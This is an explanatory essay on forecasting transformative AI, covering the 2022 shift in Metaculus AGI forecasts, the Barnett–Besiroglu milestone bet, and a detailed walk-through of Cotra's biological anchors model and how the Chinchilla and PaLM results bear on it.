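Two of the replies give reason to be cautious about reading the fall in the Metaculus date as a change of mind. One person remarked that AI announcements tend to cluster before major conferences, so several papers in a week need not mean that progress had sped up, although another person could not find a deadline that fitted. A machine-learning researcher wrote that they had already put 80% on the next 2 to 15 years, and that the news had only reinforced this. If the alarm led people like this researcher to forecast on Metaculus for the first time, the community date would have fallen even though their own dates had not.

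The timing gives Alexander's suspicion some support. Someone replied to the post that Metaculus forecasts had not changed meaningfully in recent weeks, despite the announcements. Chinchilla had been public since 29 March, so forecasters apparently did not react to it at once. By 12 April, after the alarm on LessWrong, the weak date was 2036. But forecasters may have needed a week or two to read and discuss the papers, and PaLM had been out for only eight days by then.

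If a cascade had made the weak AGI date too early, the date should have moved back later as forecasters calmed down, but it never returned to the 2030s in 2022. Gato complicates this test because it gave forecasters a new reason for early dates only a month after the April fall, which could have hidden a correction. Still, the later forecasts give no evidence that the fall was an overreaction.

### The sceptics' bet

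Two researchers thought the alarm was overdone and offered money to show it. On 9 April, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen in time:

- an AI scores above 80% in every subject of the question collection that the strong AGI question also uses;
- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
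- an AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt;
- an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a laboratory trains one model with more than 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, or on hardware worth $1 billion;
- a robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

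They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. The even-odds bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of at least two milestones happening above 50%. At 3:1, the threshold is 75%.

Critics said that these terms did not really contradict the post, because its author had given a probability of just over 30%, and a person can believe that and still decline a bet that needs 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anybody who gave AGI 30% should give the milestones much more. Others objected that money is worth little to someone who expects to be dead when the bet pays out. Two people eventually took the bet, and the retracted post's author wrote that they would probably take the 2026 version.

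The sceptics lost the bet. Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years early. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett later thought the bet had been bad even for someone with medium or long timelines. For example, he had believed that random guessing would score 20% on the question collection, when it would score 25%. The trend also already pointed to more than 90% within a few years. He was surprised that so few people who knew the tests had wanted to bet against him.

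Losing the bet did not commit Barnett to the alarmed view, since he saw a large gap between doing well on a handful of tests and reshaping the economy. But the weak AGI question is itself a handful of tests, so the outcome bears more directly on the Metaculus date than on the fear of catastrophe. Forecasters who moved that date earlier in April expected AI to pass such tests sooner, and it did so on Barnett and Besiroglu's list. Some of them may have copied each other, and such a cascade can start from good evidence, but panic alone is a poor explanation for a change that events supported so quickly.

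## How the 2020 model arrived at a median near 2050

Cotra calculated the 2052 median from numerical inputs, so a new result in AI could change it only by changing one of them, whereas a Metaculus forecaster can change a date by entering a new one.

### The calculation in outline

The biological anchors model has four inputs:

- the FLOP it would take to train one transformative model with the methods of 2020;
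- algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement year by year;
- the number of FLOP a dollar buys in each year;
- the largest sum anyone would spend on a single training run.

Multiplying the last two gives the amount of computation a project could buy in a given year. The model's output for that year is the probability that this amount meets the requirement, once the requirement has been lowered to account for algorithmic progress. Cotra explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she used a single best guess per year for each of algorithmic progress, prices and spending. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the requirement, for which she used a wide probability distribution.

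Earlier forecasters in this tradition, such as Ray Kurzweil, had estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that AGI would arrive when a computer that powerful became cheap. Their dates usually fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early, because somebody who owns a computer that could run a human mind still has to find the program. She spends most of her report trying to estimate how much computation that search would take.

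### From the brain to a training run

Three of the model's six anchors, the neural network anchors, start from the brain's computing power, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated in a separate report. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. His central estimate was about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Cotra considered this the most important number in the model, since all six anchors depend on it. There are about a thousand times fewer nerve cells than synapses, so each cell would have to do over a thousand times as much work as a synapse to change the total much. That is the reply to the usual objection that the brain must be doing more computation somewhere, for instance inside the cells.

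*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) adjusts an estimate of the brain's computation to get the amount a transformative AI (TAI) model would need. Cotra added a couple of orders of magnitude because designed things tend to be worse than their evolved counterparts. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye, takes more resources to make and resolves less detail. She then subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not need every human ability. The resulting estimate is about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process what a human processes in one second, such as three or four words of text.

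Cotra estimated the model's size from the compute needed to run it. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output, and a model would need to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs per second to match human speech and reaction times. Those ranges allow 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> parameters, and Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

She then calculated the cost of training with this formula:

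training FLOP = F × H × K × P<sup>0.8</sup>

F is the computation per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must work through before it gets feedback on its performance. Training requires K × P<sup>0.8</sup> data points, where P is the number of parameters and K is a constant.

The exponent of 0.8, which means that a model twice as large needs about 74% more data, was a compromise. Learning theory suggested an exponent of 1, with data growing in proportion to model size. Measurements on language models by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and an older study of several kinds of network gave 1.39. The Chinchilla paper later provided evidence about this exponent. With 0.8, a model of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters needs roughly 10<sup>13</sup> data points, so training takes 10<sup>16</sup>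 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP for every second of horizon. Cotra's medians are about ten times higher than this estimate, probably because she combined whole distributions rather than their midpoints.

### The horizon

The remaining term, H, reflects how long a learner must work before it gets feedback, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts. A program learning StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game to find out whether it won, and a student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, one data point is an animal's whole life and whether it reproduced.

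Short horizons may well be enough for a lot of useful work. Cotra gives the example of a customer service system, which mostly has to learn to write sensible English. It can practise this word by word, and the right reply usually depends on what the caller has just said. She thought networks trained this way could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the paid work people do.

Transforming the world economy might require longer horizons than that. Some of the necessary abilities may be ones that natural selection refined over generations lasting many years, and a machine might need similarly slow feedback to acquire them. Horizons were also getting longer as researchers moved to harder problems. The settings they used for Atari games in 2015 counted only about the next seven seconds of play, while those used for the strategy games StarCraft and Dota by 2020 counted the next five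 to ten minutes.

Cotra therefore split the neural network approach into three anchors, with horizons of 1 to 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), 1,000 to 1 million seconds (about 12 days), and 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years).

### The other three anchors

The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate of training compute. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for about 30 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while growing up. PaLM's training used more than twice that in 2022 without producing transformative AI. Cotra had already raised the estimate to a median of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2020, partly because designed systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

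At the other extreme, the evolution anchor covers the case where developers have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Cotra added up the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors in the roughly one billion years since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any moment and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The total was about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

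The genome anchor lies between these two. It assumes that the transformative model has about 750 million parameters, as many as the human genome has bytes, but takes as much computation to run as the models in the neural network anchors. Cotra thought of training it as a search for a compact set of instructions that develops into a mind, using much better search methods than evolution had. Each candidate must develop before it can be tested, so the horizon is long, from 1 to 32 years.

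For each anchor, the table gives the median requirement, the weight Cotra assigned, and how far she assumed algorithmic progress would lower the requirement.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% | 3 years | 100 times |
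| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| None is enough | | 10% | | |

(Epoch AI has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round, and some of its medians differ by up to a factor of ten.)

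The last row covers the possibility that even these amounts are too small. Cotra lowered its probability from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100 and divided the difference among the six anchors. The row also reflects the assumption the whole model depends on, that some amount of computation in this enormous range would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years if they had it today. Someone who gives that assumption only a 10% chance can't get a probability of transformative AI above 10% from the model for any year.

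### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra described the weights to Filan as the most subjective part, and almost all the criticism she had received was about them. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, while others thought that nothing using less computation than evolution would work.

Cotra first gave every anchor the same weight, then tried using only the three neural network anchors, weighted equally. Both versions had a median close to her final one. But with equal weights, the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years was quite different, and her employer cared most about that part of the forecast.

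Cotra moved away from weighting the anchors equally partly because of how machine learning worked in practice. Neural networks had always needed far more experience than humans to learn the same task, which counted against the lifetime anchor, and hardly anybody was building models that resembled the genome anchor.

The other was an argument from markets. She thought that if a transformative model cost only $1 million to train, somebody would almost certainly have trained one already, but that if it cost $30 billion, it could easily be that nobody had tried. She reduced the probability for costs in between on a sliding scale, with larger reductions for lower costs. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that this ruled out their view in advance, and she conceded that it partly did. She estimated that her dates would have been at least five and perhaps ten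 years earlier if she had left out the market argument and expected sudden rather than gradual progress. Ten years is also how far her median moved in 2022.

### Algorithmic progress

Cotra estimated the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra's other source was an older report by Katja Grace on progress in six areas, including board games and factoring large numbers. Its results were harder to convert into halving times, but the rates seemed similar or somewhat slower.

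She then assumed a slower rate. Image recognition had a clear benchmark, and many researchers were working directly on improving results with less computation. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, since none existed. Improvements would have to carry over from other tasks, and perhaps only some would. She therefore assumed that the required computation would halve every two years for the medium horizon and every three years for the short horizon. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time cuts the requirement by a factor of 180, a two-year halving time by 32, and a three-year halving time by only 10.

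Cotra based this adjustment on judgement. She told Filan that algorithmic progress was the input "we know the least about" of the three that determine when computation becomes affordable. This progress also varied the most from one kind of algorithm to another. She said she had basically nothing to go on for the limits in the last column of the table.

When she set algorithmic progress to zero during the interview, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell from about 80% to 60%.

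### One requirement, year by year

A single compute requirement can be followed through the model by hand. The natural choice is 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, the median for the medium horizon. This is roughly the middle of the whole distribution, because the anchors that require less compute hold 35% of the weight and half of the medium horizon's 30% adds another 15%.

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Training the model would have cost $300 quadrillion, more than 3,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. The 2020 assumptions reduce that cost and raise the budget as follows:

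- The requirement halves every two years until it has fallen 1,000 times.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- The largest budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra based this ceiling on what governments had spent on efforts such as the Manhattan Project, and told Filan that budgets would level off at around $800 billion.

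| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2030 | 9 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $32 billion | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 2040 | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $180 billion | 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
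| 2043 | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $510 billion | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

The two amounts meet in 2043. In 2025 the requirement is 13 million times what anybody can afford. Larger budgets contribute a factor of about 500 towards closing that gap, better algorithms about 180 and cheaper computation about 150. (In the interview, Cotra gave the doubling time for budgets as two and a half years. That would move the crossing to 2045.)

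The full model has its median nine years later, in 2052. Most of the difference probably comes from the shape of the trends. In the table, algorithms improve at full speed until 2040 and then stop. Cotra's curves bend gradually and don't level off until after 2060, so they show less progress by the 2040s.

The same shortcut puts the lifetime anchor's median requirement within reach in 2027, the short horizon's in 2035, the genome anchor's in 2042 and the long horizon's around 2060. The evolution anchor's stays out of reach this century. These dates are all somewhat too early, for the same reason, but they show how the model's total probability builds up over time. Almost all the probability in the 2020s comes from the lifetime anchor and the versions of the short horizon that need the least compute. The medium horizon then pushes the total past 50%.

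### The output and its two ends

Using the whole distribution of requirements instead of a single one, the model gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The probability rises fastest in the middle of that period. Epoch AI reports it as about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050.

Cotra also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative settings she found plausible. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 45% with the aggressive settings, 18% with her best guesses and 2% with the conservative ones. By 2100 the figures were closer together, at 90%, 80% and 60%. The median was 2040 with the aggressive settings and either 2080 or 2090 with the conservative ones, depending on the source.

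Cotra's own 2022 median was therefore already at the edge of what she thought plausible in 2020. It also fits later forecasts better than her 2020 best guess does. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten described a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible and put most forecasts at the time between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Because affordable computation is only a proxy for transformative AI, Cotra expected these figures to be too high for the near term and too low for the long run. Even if developers had enough computing power by 2030, they would still have to build training environments and make the system reliable enough to use, which could take years.

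By 2100, researchers would have had eighty years to find a cheaper way to build transformative AI. A system that was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others might be enough to transform the economy, and might cost less to train than one with a human's range of abilities. Progress in chips and algorithms might also slow without reaching the limits Cotra had set.

Filan pointed out that a project that can pay for a training run still has to wait for it to finish. A run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP on a machine that does 10<sup>20</sup> per second takes about 300 years. Cotra replied that developers could do most of the work in parallel. Training on 100 million data points might take only 1,000 sequential steps of 100,000 data points each. She was fairly confident of this for the anchors that require less compute, but not for evolution or the longest horizons, where the wait could push dates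 later. This possible delay works against her adjustment for 2100 but hardly affects her estimates for the years before the median.

Karnofsky considered the model the most informative forecast available, but he wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

### What kind of news moves the model

The affordability inputs change with ordinary economic news. When Cotra raised the budget for a training run from $1 billion to $100 billion in her spreadsheet, the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. Making budgets double every year raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 20% to 25%.

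When asked what could change her weights within five years, Cotra imagined a puzzle game in which a good player needs an hour per level and gets no feedback until the level is solved. If a network learned such a game with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would move weight towards the short-horizon anchor. The amount of computation used in training would matter more than how well the network played.

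Ajeya Cotra distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from how impressive AI has become, because people disagree so widely about how to measure that. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so AGI was a thousand years away. Others said that researchers had solved vision, hearing, language and movement and only needed to put them together, which might take a couple of years. She thought that choosing one of these measures made people far too confident.

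Cotra's own method has the opposite weakness, because it hardly takes the state of AI into account. She acknowledged that somebody could have made the basic estimate of the brain's computing power at any time since about 1950. If she had done the exercise in 2010, she could not have said whether a transformative model should be three times or ten times the size of a brain. She dealt with this by making the distribution so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little. That makes the result more robust, but it also means that a decade of real progress might have little effect on it.

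A new result, however striking, moves the model's date only if it changes the requirement, the trends or the weights. In the worked example, a requirement ten times smaller brings the crossing forward by about three and a half years. One ten times larger delays it by nearly seven, because by then algorithms have stopped improving and budgets soon reach their ceiling. Moving the crossing ten years earlier would take a requirement more than 5,000 times smaller, but one about 25 times larger would delay it by ten years. The exact figures would differ with Cotra's gradually bending curves.

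## What Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato change when put into the model

Of the three results from spring 2022, only Chinchilla changes a number in the biological anchors model, and the change makes the forecast date later. PaLM and Gato affect no inputs except possibly the weights on the six anchors. These weights are a matter of judgement, and people who accepted the model disagreed about whether to change them.

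### The Chinchilla experiment

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it is trained on. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between training a large model on little data and training a smaller one on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended very large models and relatively little data. With ten times more computation, developers were to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

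Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the rule by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text. Then they fixed nine amounts of computation and varied the size, which showed a clear best size for each amount. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

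L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows.

All three methods gave nearly the same result, that a model twice as large should be trained on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with the older rule to the learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each batch of text adjusts the model. Developers lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, even when estimating how a model would do on less data. This made short training look worse than it was and skewed their rule towards larger models. Many of their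 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

The new estimates put the best model size for the computation DeepMind had used to train Gopher at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model at the top of that range, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data, and it beat Gopher on almost every evaluation. On the benchmark used in the strong AGI question, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4% in June 2023, so Chinchilla passed that level more than a year early.

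*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups also found that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, although better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives about 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb.

### Recalculating the neural network anchors

In Cotra's formula, the data requirement grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, while under the Chinchilla rule the exponent is 1. Because the biological anchors model sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, a higher exponent means that a network of the same size needs more compute to train.

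In April 2022, the researcher Lukas Finnveden estimated how much more computation training would take, in the comments on his post *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). He made two changes to his own copy of the neural network part of Cotra's model. He raised the exponent from 0.8 to 1, and he replaced the old assumption that a network with a trillion parameters needs about 160 billion data points with Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 21.2 trillion tokens. The median computation rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 300. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5.

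Most of this increase comes from the second change. At a trillion parameters, the data requirement rises by a factor of about 130 regardless of the exponent. Extrapolating from there to Cotra's central size of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters with the new exponent adds only another factor of three. People who considered only the exponent therefore found a smaller effect. In a discussion of the Chinchilla paper, one commenter calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, which would delay transformative AI by a few years.

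Part of this correction could have been made before Chinchilla. The old formula gives about 40 billion data points for a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on 300 billion tokens by 2020. If a token counts as a data point, as in Finnveden's calculation, the formula's estimate was too low by a factor of seven or eight.

Cotra's ranges were wide enough to include the new values. In Finnveden's copy, the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.2, so the new value of 1 was one standard deviation above the old estimate. The figure for a trillion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and moved by 2.1 orders of magnitude, or 1.4 standard deviations. Chinchilla was therefore moderately surprising under the model's own assumptions, even though it raised the median by a factor of 300.

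The new rule is also uncertain for brain-sized models. A model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters would be nearly 20,000 times larger than the largest of the 400 experimental models. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high levels of computation. If so, a brain-sized model would need even more data than the rule implies.

### From orders of magnitude to years

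To convert the increase into years, one has to know how fast effective computation grows. This is the computation a project can afford, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year, so the delay is

log(10<sup>2.5</sup>) / log(3.6) ≈ 4.5 years.

That holds only while spending, chip prices and algorithms all keep improving. The worked example for the 2020 model had slower trends, and two of them stopped in the 2040s. A 300-fold increase then costs much more time:

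| What is still improving | Growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the rate in Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 times | 4.5 years |
| Everything, at the rates in the worked example | 2.6 times | 6 years |
| Budgets and chip prices | 1.9 times | 9 years |
| Chip prices only | 1.3 times | 21 years |

Once budgets reach their ceiling, a project that needs more computation has to wait for cheaper chips or better algorithms.

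In the worked example, the median requirement for the short horizon moves from 2035 to 2043, and the one for the medium horizon moves from 2043 to about 2062. The medium horizon is delayed longer because algorithms have stopped improving by 2043 and budgets reach their ceiling soon afterwards.

The delay in the full model's median is probably between 4.5 and 19 years. Cotra's trends level off more gradually than those in the worked example, and the recalculation covered only the neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight. If growth had continued at the 10.7 times a year that Astral Codex Ten reports for the years after 2020, the same 300-fold increase would have delayed the median by less than two and a half years.

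### Fixed size or fixed performance

Putting Chinchilla into the biological anchors model moves the forecast for advanced AI later. This seems perverse, because DeepMind had found how to train a better model for the same money.

Finnveden explained that whether forecasts should move earlier or later depends on what one is trying to predict. Forecasters who extrapolate AI's progress on tests should expect any given score sooner, because reaching it now takes less computation. Those who use Cotra's neural network anchors should expect AGI later, because the anchors assume a brain-sized model, and the estimated computation needed to train a model of that size has gone up.

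Another commenter on the post tried to measure the gap between the two approaches by overlaying graphs from the Chinchilla paper and extending the lines by eye. The result suggested that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would now achieve the performance that used to take 10<sup>27</sup>. With a 100-fold reduction under one approach and a 300-fold increase under the other, the two would differ by more than four orders of magnitude. He doubted the extrapolation himself because it put superhuman scores on the usual tests only about one order of magnitude away.

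Finnveden did not think the method gave the right answer. The older scaling laws already implied that data would have to grow faster once training runs became large enough. His own extrapolations had accounted for this, but the graph did not. When he tried to do the calculation properly, he found that the two papers' measures of prediction error were not comparable.

Later research supports a much smaller saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a 3.7-fold saving to the switch from the old rule to the new one, in its estimate of progress between 2017 and 2023. The saving depends on the size of the training run, so it could be larger for future models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes this dependence on size for scaling laws generally. At a rate of 3.6 times a year, a 3.7-fold saving brings a fixed level of performance forward by about one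 year.

Cotra had already assumed some progress of this kind. If the computation needed halves every two years, the forecast included a halving between 2020 and 2022, and only the part of Chinchilla's gain beyond that was a reason to shorten it. The fixed-performance reading therefore shortens the forecast, but by much less than the fixed-size reading lengthens it.

In another discussion, a critic of the fixed-size reading argued that finding a better way to train models could not make AGI harder to reach, because the old way still worked. Another participant replied that this depends on what is held constant. If the human brain learned with roughly the best balance of size and experience, a higher data requirement for a brain-sized model means AGI is harder to reach than it seemed. But if the goal is a particular level of performance, a method that reaches it with less compute makes AGI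 easier to reach.

The critic accepted the logic but not the assumption about the brain. Humans are limited both in the size of their brains and in how much they can experience, so there is no reason to expect the balance between the two to be the best one for a machine. One could also estimate the amount of data a human gets directly, without any scaling law. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, while the revised formula calls for more than 10<sup>15</sup> data points. (Using the human figure instead takes one most of the way to the lifetime anchor.)

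The fixed-size reading describes Cotra's formula correctly, but the critic has the better argument about when transformative AI will arrive. An estimate of the computation needed for a particular level of ability cannot rise just because somebody finds a more efficient way to train. A developer could still train a model of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters at the old price, but Chinchilla implies that it would perform worse than a smaller model trained for the same money. The formula contains no measure of performance, so it cannot show whether the larger model would be good enough to transform the economy.

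One way to keep the biological anchors model and avoid the odd result is to lower the estimated number of parameters as well. Under the new rule, training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model needs more data and more computation to process each piece of data. A model about 18 times smaller would cancel the whole 300-fold increase. It would have 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> parameters, still within the range that Cotra allowed. A model four times smaller, the ratio of Chinchilla to Gopher, would cancel a factor of 16 and leave a delay of a little over two years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year.

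Data could still become a bottleneck. Under the new rule, a model of Cotra's central size would need about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> training tokens, some 4,500 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Even the critics of the fixed-size reading acknowledged that a lack of data might hold developers back in practice.

### PaLM and the extrapolations from GPT-3

Google announced PaLM six days after Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla paper, and had trained the model with the older, lower ratio of data to parameters. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, fewer than one and a half per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about this size should be trained on 11 trillion tokens.

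Google's spending on PaLM was not unusually large either, so it was no reason to raise the forecast for budgets. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (Astral Codex Ten gives the round number 10<sup>23</sup>). PaLM's took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, eight times as much, a little less than two years later, which is growth of about three times a year. The 2020 model estimated that the most anybody could afford in 2025 was 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and getting there from GPT-3 would take growth of a little over four times a year.

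*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 common English-language tasks. On a set of 58 more varied tasks, it did better than the average person who had attempted them. Performance was still rising steadily with model size. PaLM could explain jokes that do not appear on the web, and it solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems on which children aged nine to twelve average 60%.

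Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* gives an earlier prediction that we can use to judge whether this progress was faster than expected. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on a range of benchmarks. Finnveden plotted each model's score against how well it predicted text, fitted S-shaped curves and extended them to larger models. When PaLM came out, he added its scores to the graph without refitting the curves. Google had not published PaLM's prediction error, so he inferred it from the model's size and training data.

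On average, PaLM was almost exactly on the curves. It was above trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on trend for common sense and reading. It was below trend for answering factual questions, completing passages and the Winograd sentences. A harder version of the Winograd sentences is one of the four tests in the weak AGI question.

Finnveden put little weight on the average because it counted every benchmark equally. The older tests were also nearly solved, which left little room to show progress. He would have expected two years of better algorithms to put PaLM above the curves, so he thought it looked somewhat below trend. Another participant in the discussion found the result unsurprising, since PaLM continued GPT-3's scaling strategy. PaLM's scores gave someone who had believed these extrapolations in 2020 no reason to expect AGI sooner.

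### Shifting weight to the lifetime anchor

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had grown tired of people expecting him to shorten his timelines after every new result. In what he called an unfair rant, he wrote that nobody could know which way a result should move his timelines without knowing what he had expected. Someone who expects impressive results, and knows they will make AGI seem closer, should already have the earlier date. Shah remembered only two major changes to his own timelines. One came when OpenAI's Dota-playing system succeeded with a much simpler training method than he had thought possible. The other came when he adopted the dates in Cotra's report, mainly because the report matched his own model and worked out the consequences.

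One commenter who replied to Shah thought that PaLM did justify a change, even for somebody who accepted the biological anchors model, because the model's dates depend on the weight given to each anchor and new evidence can change those weights. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because machines needed so much more experience than humans and partly because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if it needed so little compute. The commenter thought PaLM weakened both reasons, since it could learn many tasks from a few examples and its abilities were remarkable enough that better algorithms might be all that was missing. The commenter still found the neural network anchors useful, thought they slightly lengthened timelines, and agreed with Shah that updating on Gato "makes little sense".

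Shah accepted that evidence could change the weights on the anchors, but PaLM did not change his. He ignored the genome anchor and gave little credence to the lifetime and evolution anchors. He considered learning from a few examples weak evidence for the lifetime anchor, because bees can do it too, with far smaller brains.

In the worked example, the lifetime anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in 2027. Raising that anchor's weight from 5% to 15%, and lowering the weights of the long-horizon and evolution anchors to compensate, would therefore add about five percentage points to the chance of transformative AI by 2027. The increase would grow to as many as ten points by the 2030s, as more of the lifetime anchor's range became affordable. The original model gave only a 10% chance by 2031, so PaLM could substantially raise the near-term forecast of someone who found the argument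 for reweighting convincing.

### What would tell the anchors apart

Another person who replied to Shah argued that better performance on short language tasks was not enough to change the weights on the anchors, because it fits both the lifetime view and the view that mostly favors the neural network anchors. On the lifetime view, AI that does well at such tasks is close to general intelligence. On the neural network view, AI also masters short tasks fairly soon but needs much more training to plan over weeks or months. He thought people with very short timelines often overlooked this second possibility and assumed that the only alternative to their own view was for progress to stall.

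He proposed looking for models that generalise from shorter tasks to longer ones with unexpectedly little extra training. If a model that had learned to take single reasoning steps could string many together with little further training, that would be evidence for the lifetime anchor. Learning more short tasks would not be, nor would better results from cleverly worded instructions.

He was sceptical at first because, if long-term planning required little beyond competence at short tasks, natural selection had missed an easy way to turn bees and mice into planners. Human engineers do not usually outdo evolution by so much. He allowed that AI might be an exception, since engineers and evolution work under different constraints. Another commenter thought it quite likely that artificial networks could use computation more efficiently than brains, and that the variety of text on the internet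 might teach them more than a human's narrower experience.

The test is hard to apply because the neural network anchors also imply some generalisation from short tasks to long ones. Only more generalisation than expected would count as evidence, and Cotra's model does not predict what AI will be able to do before it becomes transformative.

PaLM offered a little evidence of the right kind. Its mathematics score came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model sees a few examples with the reasoning written out and then writes out its own steps. Narang and Chowdhery report that earlier models such as Gopher gained less from greater size on such problems. One person replying to Shah considered the growing benefit from written-out reasoning weak evidence for the lifetime anchor. The evidence does seem weak, because a school mathematics problem takes a few minutes at most, well within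 the short horizon.

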